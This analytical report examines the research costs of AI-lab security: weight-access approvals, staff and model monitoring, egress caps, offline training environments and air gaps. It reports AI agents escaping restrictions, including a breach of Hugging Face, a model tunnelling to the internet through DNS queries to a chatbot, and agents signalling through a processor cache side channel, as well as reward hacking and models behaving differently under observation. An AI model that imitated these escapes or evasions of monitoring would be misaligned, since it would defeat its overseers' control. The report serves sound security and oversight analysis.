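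The failures DORA counted were mostly broken services. An approval rule for weights exists to prevent theft, which the survey did not cover. The lack of a benefit in DORA's data is therefore not evidence that two-party control of weights is ineffective.

DORA still recommended that a colleague on the same team review each change as part of normal work, with automated tests to catch errors. A teammate already knows the project and is likely to answer sooner than a board. But a teammate may also be a friend who trusts the requester and doesn't look closely, which makes choosing a reviewer harder for a lab worried about spies. Anthropic did not say whether its second party is a teammate or someone in security.

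### Asking less often and answering sooner

Under the formula, a lab has two ways to reduce the loss without changing the speed of the experiments themselves. It can require fewer approvals or give them faster.

A lab can reduce the number of approvals it needs by approving whole classes of action in advance. Security staff might agree once that anyone on a project may run evaluations that only sample from the model, use code from an approved repository and save less than a gigabyte of output. Software then checks each job against these conditions, and only jobs that don't meet them go to a person. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns against treating all changes equally and advises teams to flag the risky ones early. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. If this cut the share of one-hour cycles needing a four-hour approval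 from 25 to 2 percent, the share of time lost to waiting would fall from 50 to about 7 percent.

Security then depends on how well the lab defines the classes of pre-approved actions. An attacker will look for a way to steal weights using only those actions, so the lab needs other defences, such as the limits on outgoing data that Anthropic also uses. Approval for a class should also expire, like individual permissions, because a harmless kind of job may become dangerous with a more capable model.

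Copying the weights is the action most worth keeping under individual review, because few researchers need to do it, which keeps *f* small, and a mistake can't be undone. Anthropic's published rule is close to this, though it covers any access to the weights, not only copying. A narrow rule does little to protect algorithmic secrets or to stop an agent from causing harm without touching the weights file. Labs worried about either will want some approvals elsewhere, but each should be worth the delay it adds.

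For the approvals that remain, a lab can set a target response time, such as 15 minutes during the day and an hour at night. In the one-hour example, 15-minute approvals would cut the loss from 50 percent to about 6 percent, even if a quarter of cycles still needed approval. DORA suggests making the normal process fast enough to use in emergencies, which would also reduce the need for break-glass access. But keeping one approver available around the clock takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, and a reviewer with a long queue can meet a 15-minute target by approving requests without checking them carefully. A lab that measures response times should also test its reviewers, for example by sending them fake requests they should refuse.

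AI reviewers could answer in seconds at any hour, and Anthropic already uses Claude for some routine code reviews. But they are a poor substitute for human reviewers when an AI agent makes the request. Two copies of the same model may miss the same problem, and an attacker who has learned to fool one can probably fool the other.

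## Monitoring of staff and of models

Monitoring lets work go ahead without prior approval, while software or people check it as it happens or afterwards. Researchers wait less than they do for approvals, unless something sets off an alarm. Labs monitor their staff mainly to catch theft, and their models mainly to catch agents that break out of their restrictions. Monitoring staff slows research mainly through interruptions, while monitoring models also takes a good deal of computing power.

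### How labs watch employees and their machines

Logging disturbs researchers least. Software records who logged in, which files they opened and how much data they moved, and other software searches these records for anything unusual. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company was improving its security logs and reducing "standing privileges", which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time instead of for one task. Better logs should barely slow researchers, but with fewer standing privileges they may have to request access more often.

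A managed device is a laptop or workstation whose settings the security team controls. The team can force updates, encrypt the disk and block the machine's access if someone steals it. Researchers lose some time to restarts and can't use their own computers for sensitive work.

Lists of approved software are more of a nuisance, because a machine with such a list refuses to run any program that is not on it. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include a list of this kind for employees' machines. Machine-learning researchers often try tools that came out the same week, which security staff have had no time to inspect. If a researcher tries one new tool a month and each review takes two days, some piece of work is held up on about one working day in ten. (These numbers are illustrative.)

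Automatic locks can stop a person's work by suspending their account or disconnecting their machine when their behaviour looks like theft. The software doesn't wait for a human decision because, at one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a 500-gigabyte model in just over eight minutes.

Monitoring software can flag innocent work as suspicious. A researcher who joins a new project may open hundreds of unfamiliar files in an afternoon and then move a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, to another cluster. If the software locks her account, she loses access to her email, her code and the cluster, and her running jobs may fail when they next need her permissions. Someone in security then has to reach her another way, confirm who she is, ask her manager about the project and restore her access. This is most likely to happen to people who work with weights, because they routinely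 make large transfers of valuable files.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and its monitoring software wrongly locks out one of them each working day. If each lockout takes three hours to resolve, the lab loses three of its 8,000 daily working hours, which is negligible. But if the lockout stops a job running on 2,000 chips, the lab also loses 6,000 chip-hours. With one real theft attempt a year, security staff will deal with about 250 false lockouts for each real attempt, and they may begin to restore access with little checking.

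### OpenAI's checks on its models

OpenAI expanded its model monitoring after some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's description in August, classifiers in the new system inspect a model's internal activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. They check for data theft, among other things, so the system also gives the weights some protection.

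OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. Alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A run can therefore continue for about an hour after the system flags it. A shorter limit would stop a dangerous model sooner, but would also pause more harmless runs that staff hadn't had time to clear.

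In August the rules covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, they covered every use with tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, and OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered all internal deployments that used tools.

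In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave a fuller account, dividing the automated checks into four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reported that OpenAI sets the first layer to catch as many risks as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Flagged activity and a random 5 percent of the rest go to the second layer, where an AI model reads the agent's recent work. An investigating agent then reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records before a person gets an alert, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

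The later layers can reduce the number of false alerts that reach people. Suppose agents produce 10,000 harmless stretches of activity a day and the first layer flags 10 percent of them. The second layer receives those 1,000, plus 450 from the random sample. If the reviewing model and the investigator each dismiss 90 percent of the false flags they see, about 15 false alerts a day reach people instead of 1,000. The layers may do worse in practice if they share blind spots, as AI reviewers of code do.

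OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and already knew what the agents had done.

In a real case in September, a model that OpenAI was training found a way to the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

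In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job's access to models. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks before it produces any output. When Control Room is told to stop a job, it cuts off the job's model output within 35 seconds. This makes the pause rule much easier to enforce, but it adds two possible delays. Any job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough. And if Control Room itself goes down, every request for model output fails until it recovers. An hour's outage each month would be only about 0.14 percent of the time, but it would stop everyone at once.

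### The 20 percent estimate on a fixed budget

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, though this varies widely by type of work. Labs have published few other figures for the resources a safeguard uses.

To work out what this means for research, take a lab with a fixed amount of computing power for inference. Let *m* be the share of its inference that it monitors. Each unit of monitored inference costs 1.2 units of computing power, and each unit of other inference costs 1. The average unit then costs 1 + 0.2*m*, so the amount of inference the lab can run, compared with no monitoring, is:

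throughput = 1 / (1 + 0.2*m*)

| Share of inference monitored | Throughput | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 2% |
| 25% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 100% | 83% | 17% |

OpenAI has not disclosed *m*, the share of its total compute that it monitors, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The share has probably grown since August because the rules now cover more work. The compute needed to monitor each unit may also have changed, so the August estimate may no longer be right even for OpenAI.

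The formula also assumes that monitoring compute is added to the inference it covers, which is how Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* interprets the estimate. But SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says monitoring "consumes" about 20 percent of the monitored compute. If that means a fifth of inference and monitoring combined, full monitoring would leave 80 percent of throughput instead of 83, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about *m*.

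Inference is only part of what a lab's chips do. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses inference to produce answers but not to update the weights. Suppose inference takes up half of a lab's computing power, and monitoring it all adds 20 percent to the computing it needs. The total computing needed for a given amount of work then rises by 10 percent, and throughput falls to 91 percent of its previous level. It would fall to 83 percent if the chips did nothing but inference.

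Research output should fall by less than throughput, because a lab short of chips can drop its least promising experiments first. It can also spend money on more chips instead of cutting experiments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi. This suggests that at least some of the compute came from other work.

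Some of this monitoring also helps research. Diario TI reported that one of OpenAI's investigating agents looks specifically for behaviour worth studying, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among its methods. A record of how a model misbehaves during real work may be more useful to a safety researcher than another experiment.

### What a false alarm costs

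Suppose a lab starts 1,000 runs a day and 1 percent of them set off a false alarm that reaches people. If one person from each of three teams spends up to half an hour on each of those ten alarms, the lab loses up to 15 person-hours a day, about the workday of two full-time employees. The 1 percent is only an illustration. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out that OpenAI has not published how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

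Fifteen hours is a small loss for a large lab, but that figure leaves out the staff who must be ready to respond to alerts. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes five people, so three teams with one post each need about 15. They can do other work between alerts, though people who expect to be woken at night probably get less done the next day.

Under OpenAI's rule, a run continues while staff investigate an alert, so the lab loses research computing to a false alarm only if staff can't clear it in time. If two of the ten runs stop for four hours each, and each uses eight chips, the lab loses 64 chip-hours. If one of the two is instead a training run on 10,000 chips, the lab loses more than 40,000 chip-hours. Staff may then feel pressure to clear alerts on large runs quickly, although those runs often involve the most capable models.

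Longer runs are also more likely to set off a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent in each hour, a 100-hour training run has a 63 percent chance of at least one.

A lab can let the user handle some alarms. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses an agent's session and prompts the user to look more closely. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This takes one person's time instead of three teams', and that person already knows the task. But the user wants the result and may let the agent continue too quickly, so this approach suits minor violations better than a suspected escape.

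More accurate monitors would reduce all of these problems, but they are hard to build when real violations are rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarised a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of "reward hacking" in agents' logs, meaning cases where an agent scored well without doing the task as intended. The models also raised about three false alarms for every two real cases they caught. This account is second-hand, and the study's task was different, so the ratio does not apply to OpenAI's system. If violations are rarer in a lab's everyday research than in the study's logs, the same models would raise more false alarms for each violation they caught.

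### The compliance budget

All these estimates assume that people follow the rules. Research at other companies suggests that they follow them less as the burden grows. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) set out to explain why employees ignore security policies. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations and found that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying, both experienced and expected.

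Beautement and colleagues use the term "compliance budget" for the limited effort each person will put into security. Every extra password, lock and form uses up some of it, and beyond a certain point people comply less. They advised organisations to use the budget where compliance matters most. If an AI lab made its researchers justify every routine download, they might become less careful with the weights.

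Seventeen interviews can show how people reason but are too few to show how common that reasoning is. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security rules. The main reason was that the rules seemed to conflict with productive work. Most of these employees were trying to do their jobs, so threatening them with punishment would not remove the conflict.

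Staff workarounds can make monitoring useless, because a thief can target the systems it doesn't cover. Suppose monitoring would catch 90 percent of thefts from the systems it covers, but staff do a tenth of their sensitive work elsewhere because the monitored systems are too slow. The lab would catch 81 percent of thefts if thieves chose targets at random, but a thief who knows about the unmonitored systems will go there and may avoid monitoring entirely. Meanwhile, the monitored systems still slow down everyone who follows the rules. Workarounds by honest employees also make odd behaviour look normal, so real theft is harder to spot in the logs.

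These findings probably apply in part to AI labs. Lab researchers also work to deadlines and are judged on results, and they are better able than most employees to build their own tools when the official ones get in the way. But they may take the threat more seriously than office workers did in 2008, especially if they think a stolen model could be dangerous. Both studies relied on employees' self-reports, and neither covered AI labs or measured lost research. They support the prediction that heavy rules will lead to workarounds, but they don't provide a basis for estimating how many.

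The compliance budget also matters only where people have a choice. OpenAI put Control Room's stopping mechanism in the software that runs the models because, as Raj reported, researchers' own code is spread across many teams and changes often. Researchers don't have to remember to switch it on. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018), a security journal article, similarly recommended making the secure option the default, so that acting insecurely takes more effort. A check that is on by default still uses computing power and interrupts runs, but it uses up less of researchers' patience.

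Other safeguards still depend on staff using their judgement, for example to describe an experiment accurately in a safety case or to investigate an alert properly. A lab could ask staff how much effort these tasks take. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a Bentham's Gaze post by a security researcher at University College London, applied economic ideas to the demands that security places on employees. A lab taking the same approach would record the hours that researchers spend on locks, reviews and alerts, and drop the demands that take the most time for the least protection.

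## Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

Monitoring software may have only minutes to stop a thief who is copying a model's weights. A lab can gain time by slowing outgoing traffic, or try to block the transfer entirely by disconnecting the machines from outside networks. These restrictions also determine what researchers can move into and out of a computing cluster and where they have to work. The table lists the restrictions, starting with the mildest.

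| Restriction | What researchers lose | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections blocked unless approved | Direct downloads of software packages and datasets; outside web services | Internal copies of packages and data |
| Egress limit | Quick export of large results | Analysis inside the network |
| Cluster cut off from the internet | Live websites and web tools for models and experiments | A stored copy of the web |
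| Full air gap | Access from an ordinary office or from home | Terminals on the isolated network; files carried in and out |
| Work only in secure rooms | Phones, personal laptops, web searches at the desk, quick export of notes and graphs | Separate internet desks; staff who inspect files |

### Blocked connections

A computer can normally connect to any address on the internet. By 2024, OpenAI's research clusters blocked outgoing connections except to destinations on an approved list, which OpenAI kept short by using private links to outside services where it could. In 2026, Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A default block leaves room for exceptions, but outsiders don't know how many either company grants or how long researchers wait for one.

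Blocking outgoing traffic also stops most downloads, because a machine has to send a request before it can receive a file. Suppose a researcher wants to try the code from a new paper. The code needs a software package that isn't on the cluster, and that package needs twenty others. She can't download any of them, so the installation fails. She also can't fetch a public dataset or send her results to a web service that graphs training runs.

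A lab can restore much of this with an internal server that supplies approved packages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described such an arrangement in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*. The environment where ChatGPT runs code for its users had no general internet access, but the standard installation tools for Python and JavaScript could fetch packages through internal servers. Although that environment is part of a product rather than a research cluster, the same method would let researchers install common packages with their usual commands. They would still be unable to install packages released that morning or not yet approved.

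The internal server needs a connection for getting new packages, which an attacker or a model can try to exploit. In August 2026, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It was also separating higher-risk workloads from the internet and making it harder for an attacker who compromised one workload to reach the rest of the network. Changes like these can leave researchers without a convenient shared tool, or require each team to run its own copy.

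### Why a speed limit suits weights

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. Because model weights are so large, a limit on all outgoing traffic slows a thief far more than most ordinary users, and unusually heavy traffic can reveal a theft in progress. Anthropic described its first controls of this kind in May 2025, when it announced its ASL-3 protections. It called them preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limit low enough that even an attacker with extensive access to its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

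Anthropic did not publish its limit, so take an illustrative cap of 10 megabytes a second and the one-trillion-weight model from earlier.

| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | Less than a millisecond |
| Activations from one layer, for one million tokens | 33 gigabytes | 55 minutes |
| A quarter of the weights, at four bits each | 125 gigabytes | 3.5 hours |
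| All the weights, at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 14 hours |
| All the weights, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 2.3 days |
| Activations from all 100 layers, for one million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | 3.8 days |

Customers would hardly notice this cap. At about four bytes of text per token, it allows 2.5 million output tokens per second. Most researchers who only sample from the model could also work within it.

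A cap on outgoing data would delay an interpretability researcher who needs to move a model's activations off the isolated network. Suppose each of the model's 100 layers produces 16,384 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number. One token then produces about 3.3 megabytes of activations, some 800,000 times the size of its text. One million tokens, or roughly eight novels, produce 3.3 terabytes. These activations take up more space than the weights, so a cap that delays a thief for two days would delay the researcher for almost four. The lab can't simply exempt files labelled as activations, because a thief could give stolen weights the same label.

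The analysis therefore has to happen inside the network. A researcher might want to train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and predicts, for example, whether the model is producing a false statement. A simple probe on one layer of this model has about 16,384 weights and takes up 33 kilobytes. If the researcher trains it next to the data, they can send the probe and a few graphs out of the network in well under a second. But the lab has to provide storage, chips and analysis software inside the network, and the researcher can't take the full dataset elsewhere when a different tool would work better.

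If 200 researchers equally share a cap of 10 megabytes a second, each gets 50 kilobytes a second, and exporting a one-gigabyte file takes five and a half hours. Labs also have to decide which network boundary the cap applies to. If it covers traffic between a lab's own data centres, moving a 2-terabyte checkpoint from one to another would take 2.3 days. A lab could exempt that traffic, but a thief could then take the weights from whichever site had the weakest defences.

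A patient thief can stay well below the cap. At 100 kilobytes a second, the full 2 terabytes would take 231 days, by which time the lab might have a better model. The compressed quarter would take about two weeks. A lab therefore needs to track the total data each account or machine sends over weeks, as well as the transfer speed.

Limits on how much data can leave a network do little to contain a model, because it needs to send only a few hundred bytes to get outside help. Containment depends on controlling where even small amounts of data can go. The OpenAI model that reached the live internet in September 2026 got there by sending questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, and no practical speed limit would have stopped it.

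### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI set out a much stricter arrangement in October 2026, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained that models in development, unlike released models, may not have completed their safety and alignment training. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the company said it had built an "offline world", a cached version of the web where models can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

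When an agent in training searches for something, the environment returns results from an index of cached pages, and when the agent opens a result, it gets the saved copy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can communicate only with other authorised agents.

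OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", Engadget reported. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI said a live connection is useful for teaching web skills but could also let a misaligned agent affect systems beyond the company's control. OpenAI is therefore claiming that the cached web is a good enough substitute. News coverage of the change, including UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, said it was unknown how well the cached web works compared with the live one.

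Playtech's *OpenAI își izolează modelele AI de internet în timpul antrenării* pointed out that saved pages go out of date and that a simulation can't reproduce everything real websites do. For example, a saved flight-booking page can show the flight and its price, but the booking button does nothing unless someone has built a working imitation of the airline's system. On the real site, the price might change during booking, the session might expire, or the site might require proof that the user is human. An agent that never meets these problems in training may handle them badly after release, and researchers would learn about the weakness later than they would have with live access.

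The cached web also lets researchers test different models on the same pages and rerun old experiments under the original conditions. Live pages change, so two models tested on them a month apart may face different tasks.

"Most evaluation" implies that some tests still need the live internet, probably including tests of whether an agent can cope with today's websites. A lab could run these tests under tighter supervision or leave them until the model has passed its other safety checks, but either would delay the results. According to Engadget, OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what those safeguards would be.

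Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. This was in addition to the block on most traffic from its clusters. It isn't clear whether Anthropic replaced the live web with a stored copy of its own.

### The connections that remained

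OpenAI's training environment was not fully air-gapped. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reported that, according to the company, running and monitoring experiments requires some outside connections. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

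Researchers depend on metrics to see whether a run is improving, logs to work out why it failed, and authentication to log in. The connections that carry this data can be very slow and still be useful. A run that reports 1,000 four-byte numbers every second sends four kilobytes a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take almost 16 years to leave, but a model could still easily exchange messages with the outside.

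OpenAI set teams of its most cyber-capable models to look for ways out. Business Standard reported that they found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services, each of which gave them limited internet access. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. The two accounts can both be true, since a weakness may be real but hard to use without being noticed. OpenAI patched software and tightened its network rules. Diario TI reported that the company also limited DNS lookups to approved domains and record types, and cautioned that OpenAI's account is not a full independent audit.

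The agents also found a way to communicate without a network. Two agents in separate virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) passed test secrets through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent removed selected data from the cache, and the other timed how long it took to reload. The Vanguard USA reported that OpenAI added checks to its monitoring to catch this. A lab could instead give each sensitive task its own physical machine, but tasks too small to fill a machine would leave some of its computing power idle.

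By November, OpenAI was describing three barriers: sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". This wording was stronger than in October, when OpenAI acknowledged outside connections. The company may have closed more of those connections in the meantime, or it may not count tightly controlled service links as internet access.

### Why disconnecting a cluster is hard

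In September 2026, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company had previously confirmed, complained on X about people who asked why labs don't just unplug their models. According to UNN, which relayed the post from TechCrunch, the engineer said that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments in which models train. The engineer thought the problem could be solved, but that it would take more than putting a model in a sandbox.

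The number of changes matters because any of them could accidentally give the model a way out. Suppose 2,000 researchers each change one environment a week, or 400 changes per working day. If one change in 1,000 makes this mistake, a new way out appears every two and a half working days on average. A lab could have someone review all 400 changes, but researchers would have to wait for approval. It could also block outside connections at the edge of the cluster, so that a mistake in one environment wouldn't be enough to let the model out. Researchers could then keep changing environments quickly, as long as they didn't need new outside connections.

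Moving existing work behind such a boundary also takes time. After the July breach, OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined its research workloads one by one. An experiment that downloads a file halfway through may need only a stored copy of it, but if an experiment calls an outside company's service, staff may have to build a replacement.

As an OpenAI employee, the engineer knows the work but also has a reason to explain why the company's isolation failed. OpenAI's later change supports both sides of the argument. Within weeks of the post, the company had removed live internet access from frontier training, as many of the engineer's critics had wanted, but doing so required a large cached copy of the web, several layers of barriers and an extensive search for weaknesses.

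### Isolating the researchers as well

OpenAI's offline environment restricts what the model can reach, but not necessarily what the people running the experiment can. A researcher can look up an error message on her laptop while the model she is training cannot browse the live web. If the lab lets her manage the run remotely, she can also start and monitor it from home.

This leaves open one of the main routes for stealing weights. Someone who takes over her account may be able to use the same remote connection, whether or not the model can browse the web. A full air gap would close that route by removing every connection between the cluster and outside networks, but it would also end her remote access.

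In 2024, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term that understates the compromises needed for AI systems, which are inherently connected. It preferred flexible isolation that lets systems work offline, separated from untrusted networks. This vagueness matters in practice because "cut off from the internet" may mean that a researcher can no longer install packages directly, or that she must move to another state.

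Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that an air gap would in effect require research teams to be based inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to UNN. He called this a huge overhead and wasn't sure that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. Adler had also criticised labs' existing security, telling Nolan a month earlier that they still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

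His objection applies to air-gapped data centres, so OpenAI's decision to take models offline doesn't refute it. OpenAI kept the connections its staff need to run and monitor experiments, which avoided most of the burden he described but gave up some of the protection against theft that an air gap provides.

Adler's point is strongest if the isolated network ends at the data centre's walls, because researchers would then have to work on site. Data centres are often built where land and electricity are available, far from where researchers live. A lab with clusters in three states would have to split its teams between them or move people whenever a project moved to another cluster. Some researchers would probably leave for a rival that let them stay in San Francisco.

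An isolated network can extend beyond one building. Governments connect distant sites to secret networks through encrypted lines, and a lab could link a data centre in Iowa to guarded rooms in its San Francisco office in the same way. Researchers could not work from home, but for most of them, commuting to a guarded room would be a much smaller burden than moving near a data centre. The encryption equipment at each end would become a target, and a strict definition of an air gap might rule out the line.

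### What changes inside a secure room

The rooms need guarding because people can carry data across an air gap. A 20-terabyte hard drive is about the size of a paperback book. Carrying a full one on a two-hour trip moves data at an average of 2.8 gigabytes a second, almost 280 times the illustrative cap. The lab therefore has to keep phones, personal laptops and storage devices out of the rooms, and may have to search people as they leave.

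To read a new paper or search for an error message, researchers on an isolated network have to go to another desk or use whatever copies of outside material the lab keeps on the network. Four ten-minute trips a day would take 40 minutes, or about 8 percent of an eight-hour day. Better internal libraries and an AI model running on the isolated network could eliminate many of these trips.

Failures at night waste more computing time. If a run on 10,000 chips stops at eleven in the evening and nobody can examine it until eight the next morning, the lab loses 90,000 chip-hours. With remote access, someone might fix it from home in an hour. A night shift would reduce the loss, but it would need at least two people, because RAND's rule for SL5 is that nobody works alone.

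Staff have to bring new software into an isolated network by hand, usually after scanning it for malicious code. A lab could automate part of this with a data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction. Packages and fresh copies of web pages could then flow in without opening a route out. This would reduce waiting, but a malicious package could still damage work inside the network, so the lab would need to inspect what it imports.

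Researchers also need to move results out of the isolated network. A light review of these exports can be enough to protect the weights. A thief who hid one megabyte of stolen weights in exported graphs every day would need about 5,500 years to remove 2 terabytes, so software that checks each file's size and format would catch most serious attempts. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, since a single graph can reveal that a new training method works and roughly how well. Someone has to read each export and understand the research well enough to recognise a secret, and the people best able to do that are usually researchers, who have to take time from their own experiments.

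## What safety researchers and outside evaluators lose

Strict security slows all research, but it may slow safety research more than research on making models more capable. Safety researchers study how models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Nobody has a general theory that predicts how a new model will behave, so they do much of their work by experimenting on the most capable model available. For instance, they try out new safety training on it or test whether it can get past the software that monitors it. Letting many people run many kinds of experiment on a lab's best model gives thieves more chances to steal the weights.

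### Which delays have appeared

If this argument is right, restricting access to weights causes six kinds of delay. Labs have introduced restrictions that could cause most of them, but have published very little about how much time researchers lost.

| Predicted delay | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Waiting for approval to run experiments, use new tools or unlock a workspace | Anthropic requires approval to open weights and restricts the software on staff machines; the length of the waits is unknown |
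| Bans on some experiments, especially those that export a lot of data | Anthropic limits outgoing data; the effect on experiments is still a prediction |
| No direct use of the newest models to speed up research | Observed at OpenAI, which restricted internal access to two models in 2026 |
| Fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with | Observed at OpenAI during work on o1, according to unnamed sources |
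| Fewer results from other teams | Observed in the same case, though nobody measured the loss |
| Lower morale as security separates teams and interrupts work | Some complaints about the o1 rules; otherwise a prediction |

One of the two restricted models was trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of this model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned. It paused access to contain the model, not to prevent theft, but researchers who wanted to use the model still lost access. The episode also supports the argument for broad access, since OpenAI found the failures by letting people use the model.

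### Do capabilities researchers need the same access?

Security restrictions may slow safety research more than capabilities research, depending on how much each group needs the newest model. Some capabilities researchers clearly do need it, for example to debug a large training run. Others can test a new architecture or mix of data on small models and use the results to estimate how a large one would perform. Safety researchers can't do this when they study behaviour that appears only in capable models. But much safety work needs only the model's answers.

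A lab can also choose which researchers wait longer for access. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would move safety and alignment workloads to its secured environments first, which should let the researchers who run them resume work before others.

Suppose 60 percent of safety experiments and 30 percent of capabilities experiments need the newest model, and new restrictions double the time these experiments take. Safety researchers then complete about 38 percent fewer experiments in a year, and capabilities researchers about 23 percent fewer. If the lab prioritizes safety requests and this halves their added delay, the loss for safety researchers also falls to about 23 percent.

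Slower capabilities research also gives safety researchers more time before the next model arrives. If safety requests get no priority, the next model in this example takes 30 percent longer to build, so safety researchers complete only about 19 percent fewer experiments before it arrives.

These shares are illustrative, and without real data nobody can say whether safety research as a whole loses more. Interpretability research probably does, because it depends heavily on access to a model's internals.

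### What outputs can't show

Suppose interpretability researchers want to know whether a model that gives a false answer has the true one stored internally. They ask it many questions and record its activations as it answers. They then look for a pattern that distinguishes true answers from false ones, and change that pattern during a new run to see whether the answer changes too. Researchers can't record or change activations through an interface that returns only text. If the interface also returned activations, they still couldn't change them. Exporting activations is also slow, and in the earlier example, moving them for one million tokens took longer than moving the weights.

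In an opinion piece on security for AI research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish called interpretability "almost impossible without gradient access". This overstates the need for gradients, since the experiment above requires only activations. They also considered output-only tests too shallow for a good audit and unreliable for finding inputs that make a model misbehave.

Outputs can still show what a model does in a given situation and how often. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to work out how a model that knows someone is watching would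 behave in ordinary use.

### What labs offered outsiders in 2026

Outside evaluators get only the access a lab chooses to give them. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, some told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. If the connection allowed 500 conversations an hour, the 30,000 in the example would take 60 hours. Axios attributed these constraints to the pace of development and the price of computing power, so they may have little to do with security.

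A few outsiders got much deeper access that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

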